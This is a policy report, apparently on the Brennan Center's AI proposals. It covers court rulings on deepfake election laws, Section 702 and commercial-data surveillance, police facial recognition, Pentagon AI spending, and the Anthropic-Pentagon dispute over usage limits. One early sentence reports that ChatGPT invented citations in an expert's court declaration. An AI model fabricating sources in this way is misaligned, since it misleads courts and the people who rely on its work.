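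Minnesota's deepfake ban is still in force, but no court has decided whether it is constitutional. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to block it, for reasons that had little to do with that question. Kohls had no standing to challenge the law because it did not cover his labeled parody. His fellow plaintiff, a state legislator, lost because she had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). X Corp. has also challenged the law. In December 2025 a judge rejected its early attempt to block the law because the company had not shown that the law could harm it, as Weld (2025) reported in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*.

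In the Minnesota case, one of the state's experts on deepfakes submitted a declaration with citations that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge threw the declaration out. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) objects that the law has no exception for parody, although Weiner and Norden had listed Minnesota among the states that have one.

A disclosure law also suffered a setback in September 2026, when a federal judge found that Montana's requirement for disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content was probably unconstitutional (MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026)). The ruling favored a PAC accused of breaking the law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). The Center thought the government could most easily require campaign groups like this one to use labels.

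### Would the Center's narrower design survive?

The ban on false voting information has the best chance of surviving a court challenge. The California judge suggested that the state could limit its law to demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. The Supreme Court also wrote in a 2018 case that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

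However, a later ruling casts doubt on even that ban. The ruling concerned a separate Minnesota law against knowingly false voting information, which the Center had cited as similar to the federal bill it supports. The law applies within 60 days of an election to anyone who knows a statement is false and intends to keep someone from voting. The Minnesota Voters Alliance wanted to keep arguing that people still serving a felony sentence outside prison cannot vote, although a state statute says they can. Judge Stras (2026), in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, wrote for an Eighth Circuit panel that the law probably violated the First Amendment as applied to the group. The panel ordered a preliminary injunction for the group.

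Part of that reasoning would not apply to a false date. The Alliance was making a disputed legal argument based on the state constitution, whereas the date of an election is not open to reasonable dispute. Minnesota also had contact details for every person under supervision and could simply have told them their rights. Officials would find it much harder to reach everyone who saw a fake video the night before an election.

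Other parts of the reasoning would apply to the Center's 60-day deepfake ban. Stras refused to treat false statements about voting as a category outside the First Amendment, so strict scrutiny would still be the test. He faulted the law for letting injured people sue, because opponents could use lawsuits to harass a group, and for banning lies that keep eligible people from voting but not lies that encourage ineligible people to vote. The ban has both features, and the Center specifically wants voters and voter assistance groups to be able to sue. The court objected most strongly to orders that stop speech in advance, but much of the ban's purpose is to stop falsehoods such as a wrong voting date before they spread.

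A narrow ban on false voting dates and places would probably survive a court challenge if public officials alone could enforce it, and if they punished offenders afterward instead of seeking court orders in advance. Even then, its survival would be uncertain in the Eighth Circuit. The proposed ban on fake evidence of fraud is less likely to survive because it resembles California's rule against undermining confidence in an election, though the Center's version requires intent. A ban on deepfakes of opponents would probably fail for much the same reasons AB 2839 did.

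The labels the Center proposes are better designed than those in California and Montana. Their wording is brief, and they would apply to flattering fakes as well as hostile ones, mostly in paid ads. These differences should help, but the Center's early confidence that disclosure would be easy to defend now looks too strong. To be safe, a law would have to exempt satire completely, without requiring it to carry a label.

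The R Street Institute thinks neither kind of rule is worth having, because it doubts that AI changes election results and prefers rebuttal. This is a good argument against broad deepfake bans, and doubts about whether labels work strengthen it. It is less persuasive about a fake voting date spread just before an election, when a rebuttal may come too late.

### Federal rules and bills

The advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to write a rule against deceptive deepfakes by candidates. In September 2024 the commission declined, saying that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban mainly stops candidates and their agents from posing as an opponent. It does not generally apply to deepfakes by independent groups, which the Center's proposed labels would cover.

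The FCC proposed its own disclosure rules for AI in broadcast political ads. But *State and Regulatory Agency Approaches to Limiting Deepfakes in Political Advertising* explains that both agencies claimed authority over the subject. A 2024 Supreme Court decision also made it harder for agencies to use old laws to regulate new problems. Congress would be a more reliable source of national rules.

The Center most clearly backs the Deceptive Practices Act, with its own amendments. When the Center published the *Agenda*, the bill had been in Congress since 2021 without a vote. The Center also thought a bill to deny Section 230 protection to generative AI deserved serious consideration. Weiner and Norden used the Honest Ads Act, which would require large platforms to keep public records of political ads, as a model for platform rules. They cited the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bipartisan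 Senate bill to ban some deepfakes of candidates, as an example of a ban that exempts parody and satire, but did not endorse it outright.

Ruppert published the Center's legislation tracker on November 9, 2026. It covers AI bills of every kind and is meant to help the public follow different approaches to regulation, so a bill's inclusion does not mean the Center supports it. The Center introduced the tracker by citing "growing momentum" for regulation. The number of bills is a poor measure of that momentum, since members of Congress introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2023 and 2024 while the states did most of the lawmaking on deepfakes.

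The *Agenda* takes no explicit position on federal preemption of state AI laws. The Center directs most of its proposals to both Congress and the states, and it expected states to have "a major role" because it did not know what Congress or the Trump administration would do. A broad federal ban on state AI laws would block much of that program, so the Center would have good reason to oppose one, but this is an inference. The *Agenda* also takes no position on general AI safety bills, which deal with dangers such as catastrophic misuse or loss of control of advanced systems. Its proposals for developers concern harm to voters, elections and privacy.

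## Its work on government surveillance and military AI

The Center's surveillance proposals would restrict the government, whereas its election proposals would mostly regulate campaigns and AI companies. Since about 2013, its Liberty and National Security team has studied how intelligence agencies, homeland security officials and police use AI. The team worries most about agencies gathering data about people, combining it, using software to search or score it, and then acting on the result.

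### From data to decision

Some legal checks apply, and Goitein (2026), in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, told the Senate Judiciary Committee where many of them fail. Several of her examples involve Section 702, the law that allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad, which also captures Americans' communications. The ACLU and Brennan Center for Justice's *Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024) describes other gaps.

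| Step | A check that applies | A gap |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | The government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history. | An agency can buy similar data from a data broker without a warrant. |
| Combine | Homeland Security and the FBI publish privacy assessments of systems that hold personal data. | They often publish them late or skip them, and many national security systems don't need one. |
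| Search and score | FBI agents need internal approval to search Section 702 data for an American. | No judge has to approve the search. |
| Act | Prosecutors must tell defendants when evidence comes from Section 702. | Travelers whom a risk-scoring system selects for extra questioning may never learn why. |

Officials who screen visa applicants collect their social media handles and need no warrant to read their public posts. Since 2024, these officials have also been able to search Section 702 data for the communications of anyone seeking to travel to the United States, without suspecting that person of anything. Some of those searches have improperly targeted Americans.

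The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also runs the Automated Targeting System, which uses secret rules to assess whether a traveler is a threat. These assessments can lead to long detentions at the border or unexplained visa denials. In 2024 the public did not know whether DHS had added AI to this system, so the system is better evidence of opaque screening than of AI screening. However, DHS had updated a privacy assessment in 2023 to cover machine learning tools for analyzing its data. DHS privacy and civil rights staff review the paperwork for such tools, but the Center says operational officials easily overrule them.

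Large language models could make the third step much more powerful. Older software usually linked records through a shared name or phone number. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a Just Security article by a Center author, explains that a language model can also identify people from what they write and how they write it. In recent studies, these models matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and inferred people's politics from text that never mentioned politics. An analyst could therefore start with a political view and ask for everyone who seems to hold it.

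The same article warns that models make confident mistakes and that analysts may trust them too much. Some of its evidence concerns older models, including one that OpenAI described in 2023. Better models would reduce the danger of error but also make it easier to profile people accurately.

### Is there evidence that the tools work?

In December 2023 Patel told a Senate forum on AI and national security that the Center had found "scant publicly available evidence" that many of these tools work. It had found considerable evidence of risks to privacy and civil rights. Her strongest support came from the government's own reviews of social media screening:

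- A 2016 DHS brief on vetting refugees found that social media produced no clear links to security concerns, even for applicants whom other checks had flagged.
- In 2017 the department's inspector general found that DHS had not measured whether the screening worked.
- Intelligence officials who used social media handles to vet visa applicants later concluded that the handles added "no value."

Patel also described how an intelligence office at DHS compiled dossiers on racial justice protesters in 2020. The office used Tangles, a tool whose maker claims it can infer the feelings people express online and map their networks of friends and family. A review by the department's lawyers found that staff felt pressure to produce intelligence supporting the Trump administration's political message, and that some did not understand the difference between protected speech and a threat.

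These reviews are good evidence that early social media screening did little for security. They are weaker evidence about today's tools, which interpret language much better, and a secret program could have successes that outsiders never hear about. Still, an agency that wants to screen millions of people should be able to show that the screening works, at least to an independent reviewer with a security clearance.

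The Center and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) proposed such a reviewer in their 2024 comment. They asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that examines counterterrorism programs, to investigate how the government uses AI to:

1. collect and analyze communications, social media and other sensitive data
2. screen travelers and immigrants
3. recognize faces
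4. recommend targets for lethal strikes
5. protect "soft targets" in the United States

They wanted the board to list the systems in use, push agencies to declassify basic facts about them, and call for a halt to any that were unreliable or had not been tested enough. This plan now looks hard to carry out. Goitein wrote in the Brennan Center's *Beyond Pulte, Congress Cannot Renew Spy Law Without Reforms* (2026) that President Trump and his appointees had "gutted" the board.

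### Police and facial recognition

The Center's work on police AI overlaps with its work on intelligence because police and intelligence agencies share tools and information. The DHS intelligence office sends its reports to tens of thousands of police officers. Georgia officials cited DHS's descriptions of extremism to support a racketeering indictment of 61 protesters.

Patel's statement also covered facial recognition. She cited a 2022 study by researchers at Georgia State University, which found that police use of the technology contributes to larger racial disparities in arrests. She also cited *Politico*'s review of about 11 months of facial recognition requests by New Orleans police, which found that they almost always used the technology to look for Black people. The New Orleans records show whom the police searched for, not how often the software was wrong. But false matches have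 led to several wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people.

The FBI had access to more than 640 million face photos by 2019. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FBI had tested how often its face recognition system found a person who was in the database, but only in one scenario. It had not tested how often the system matched the wrong person. The FBI reasoned that a match was only a lead, so it could not be a false identification. That reasoning is weak, because a search could return as many as 50 candidates for an agent to choose from. A 2023 GAO report found that almost none of the agents who used Clearview AI, a commercial tool built on photos taken from the internet, had training in it.

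### The national security exemptions

Patel wanted the FBI to meet the testing and transparency rules that the Biden administration was then drafting for civilian agencies. Those rules exempted much of what the Center worries about. A 2022 law on government AI exempted the intelligence agencies entirely and excused the Defense Department from listing its AI systems. President Biden's 2023 executive order also exempted "national security systems," a category that covers all intelligence activities and classified systems. The Center objected that some of the government's most consequential uses of AI would be subject to the weakest rules.

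Biden issued a separate memorandum for national security AI in 2024. It prohibited a few uses and required agencies to assess the risks of others, but an agency could waive safeguards that would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." Agencies could renew those waivers indefinitely and did not have to give Congress their lists of high-impact systems.

President Trump rescinded the memorandum on June 5, 2026. The replacement says national security AI must respect civil liberties, but leaves the details of how agencies should ensure this to a framework planned for September.

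Some exemptions make sense, since a public description of an intelligence tool could help its targets avoid it. The Center accepts that some information must stay secret and asks agencies to publish unclassified summaries instead. This seems a reasonable compromise, although an agency's own summary can't replace an outside audit.

### Section 702 and the fight over a warrant

Under Section 702, intelligence agencies can make American phone and internet companies turn over the communications of foreigners abroad, including their emails to people in the United States. A special court approves the general procedures once a year, but not the individual targets. The government had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the anoni.net community.

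Goitein's main objection is that FBI agents can search the stored data for a particular American's communications without a warrant. They have searched for those of members of Congress, journalists, tens of thousands of protesters and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. From 2018 to 2024 the law did require a warrant in a small class of criminal investigations, but Goitein told the Senate that the FBI never complied.

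The Brennan Center wants agents to get a warrant, or a similar order from the surveillance court, before they read an American's messages. As the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law explains, the reform proposal has exceptions for emergencies, for people who consent and for some searches to identify the targets of cyberattacks. Agents could also check whether the database contained anything about a person before applying for an order.

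Goitein also wants Congress to narrow a 2024 provision that greatly expanded the kinds of businesses the government can compel to help, and to end the suspicionless travel searches. She would give independent lawyers a larger role before the surveillance court, which often hears only from the government. The Senate passed a version of that last reform by 77 to 19 in 2020, but the bill containing it never became law.

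Supporters of Section 702 make a serious case for it. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the program, according to NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes a warning from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that losing the program would increase the risk to American forces. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026) notes that Congress made 56 changes to the program in 2024. The FBI's recorded searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

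The drop suggests that internal rules can help. But Goitein pointed out that the FBI had failed to track searches made by one method, so nobody knows the true total. The 60 percent figure shows the value of collecting foreigners' communications, which a warrant rule would still allow, but not how often agents need to read an American's messages without a warrant.

Courts disagree on whether the Constitution already requires a warrant. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, a 2019 appeals court opinion and a 2024 trial court ruling support such a requirement, while the surveillance court has rejected it.

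### What Congress did in 2026

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026, but short extensions kept it in force until June. In April a senator entered the Center's explainer on the program into the Congressional Record. The Center also signed a coalition letter (available from the Consumer Federation of America) warning that AI would make existing privacy violations easier to scale and harder to detect.

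CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported that the Senate failed to advance a renewal of Section 702 on June 5, when seven Republicans joined Democrats against it. Six days later the House rejected a short extension, 198 to 218, according to *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (2026), by Dave DeCamp of Antiwar.com. Section 702 lapsed on June 12.

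The warrant dispute was only part of the reason. Many Democrats also objected to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence background, as acting director of national intelligence. Goitein argued that the renewal was already in trouble because Republican leaders would not allow votes on reforms.

The surveillance continued after the lapse because the court had approved a new year of collection in March. The Center reads the law as keeping that approval valid until March 17, 2027. Companies that refuse to cooperate could face fines of $250,000 a day or more. The Center did not get its warrant rule or an end to the program, but Congress had more time to debate reform.

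That debate resumed after the midterms. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, wanted a renewal before the new Congress arrived. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, described one plan to attach it to the annual defense bill. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to do so.

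### The commercial data loophole

A warrant rule for Section 702 would not stop agencies from buying personal data. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company disclose a week of a customer's location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended that reasoning to shorter periods. Agencies argue that these rulings apply only when the government compels a company to hand over data, and that they can buy the same kind of data without a warrant. The Center calls this gap the data broker loophole, or the commercial data loophole.

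A privacy law from 1986 has a similar gap. It bars phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it doesn't cover most data brokers. A company can sell the records to a broker, which can then sell them to an agency. The FBI, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Defense Intelligence Agency have all bought location data. US Special Operations Command bought location data that came from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

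The Center supports the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need legal process to obtain. The House passed it in 2024 with votes from both parties, but the Senate did not take it up. Goitein also backs the broader Government Surveillance Reform Act and wants Congress to include limits on buying data in any renewal of Section 702. These limits are one of the Center's strongest proposals because agencies could still get records for real investigations, but would have to meet the same legal standard whether they bought or demanded them.

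The Center also opposes the Justice Department's demands for state voter files and tracks them publicly. Since 2025 the department has demanded full files from most states, often including driver's license numbers and partial Social Security numbers, and it has sued many of the states that refused. The main question is whether the federal government has the authority to collect these files.

### "The Business of Military AI"

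The Center extended this work to the armed forces in March 2026 with *The Business of Military AI*. Toh and Ayoub (2026) investigated what AI the Pentagon was buying, from whom and under what rules. They analyzed federal contract data and other public records and interviewed experts on AI and defense. They focused on the uses most likely to harm civilians, such as software that picks targets. They had no access to classified contracts.

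The report's best-known figure should be read with some care. Toh and Ayoub wrote that, according to spending forecasts, AI-related programs "could surpass $75 billion," but days later the Brennan Center for Justice's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) stated more firmly that the Pentagon had allocated at least about $75 billion since 2016.

Five of the programs in the report add up to about $75 billion: $25 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield, up to $22 billion for augmented reality headsets, up to $10 billion for Palantir software, and about $9 billion each for autonomous aircraft and cloud computing. Several of these figures are ceilings. The Army had committed only $71 million under the Palantir agreement, according to the report's appendix, and the headset program had cost about $1.5 billion by 2023. The Golden Dome figure also covers much besides AI, but the total leaves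 out secret programs. The $75 billion is therefore a rough measure of the Pentagon's plans, and the original wording is more accurate than the later one.

The findings on contractors are firmer. Palantir, which makes data analysis software, earned $903 million from defense contracts in fiscal 2025, and Anduril, which makes drones and surveillance towers, earned $912 million. Anduril's defense revenue typically grew by 143 percent a year from 2016 to 2025, and Palantir's by 54 percent, but both started from a small base. Lockheed Martin took in $76 billion in 2025, about 40 times their combined total.

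Toh and Ayoub found that many AI purchases avoid ordinary controls on price. Contractors normally have to certify their costs on large contracts that attract little competition, but the Pentagon can exempt military software by treating it as a "commercial" product. It also increasingly uses flexible agreements meant for prototypes. Spending on these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to the GAO.

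Testing has weakened at the same time. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees tests of major weapons. The report also discusses Maven, a system that finds targets in drone and satellite images. According to a 2024 *Bloomberg* article it cites, Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good conditions and 30 percent in snow, compared with 84 percent for soldiers. Newer versions may do much better, but the public can't know without new test results.

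The Pentagon's rules allow weapons that choose and attack targets without further human input. Senior officials must first review whether a design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment," but the rules don't define how much is enough. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever required this review.

Toh and Ayoub recommended that:

- the White House narrow the waivers in Biden's national security memorandum
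- the Pentagon expand its testing office and negotiate for the data it needs to audit commercial systems
- Congress write AI safeguards into law, define the human judgment that autonomous weapons require, and ban those that fall short
- Congress require certified prices on contracts above $750,000, instead of the current $10 million
- Congress hire its own technical experts and tighten its rules on campaign money and lobbying

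Three months later, Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum, which made the first recommendation obsolete. His decision also strengthened the argument for the third, because a president can't cancel a statute in the same way.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The report came out during a dispute over who could set limits on military AI. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. After the military reportedly used Claude in its January 2026 attack on Venezuela, the two sides argued over those limits. The Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use," and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and moved to bar it from defense contracts. Anthropic sued. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google.

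Center staff shared Anthropic's concerns about both uses. Toh and Ayoub wrote that using AI models to analyze Americans' sensitive data on a large scale would conflict with the Fourth Amendment, and that automating lethal decisions without enough human oversight could violate the laws of war. But they mainly called for Congress to set the limits.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer replied that no extra restriction was necessary because law and policy already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. The Constitution, the surveillance statutes and the military's own procedures limit what the Pentagon can collect. But the Center's article in Just Security pointed out that the Pentagon does not count bulk purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance. A promise to obey current law therefore does not cover these purchases, the practice that worries the Center most, until courts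 or Congress close the loophole.

The Pentagon has a better argument about who should decide. Voters can replace a president or a member of Congress but have no say over a software company's terms of use. A commander also needs to know that a supplier won't withdraw a tool during a lawful operation. The Center's own report partly supports this argument, warning that the military already depends too heavily on systems private companies control.

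However, this argument is strongest when elected officials have written the rules, and Congress has done little to regulate military AI. Without a statute, a contract may be one of the few enforceable limits, but it is fragile because the Pentagon can turn to a company that asks for fewer restrictions.
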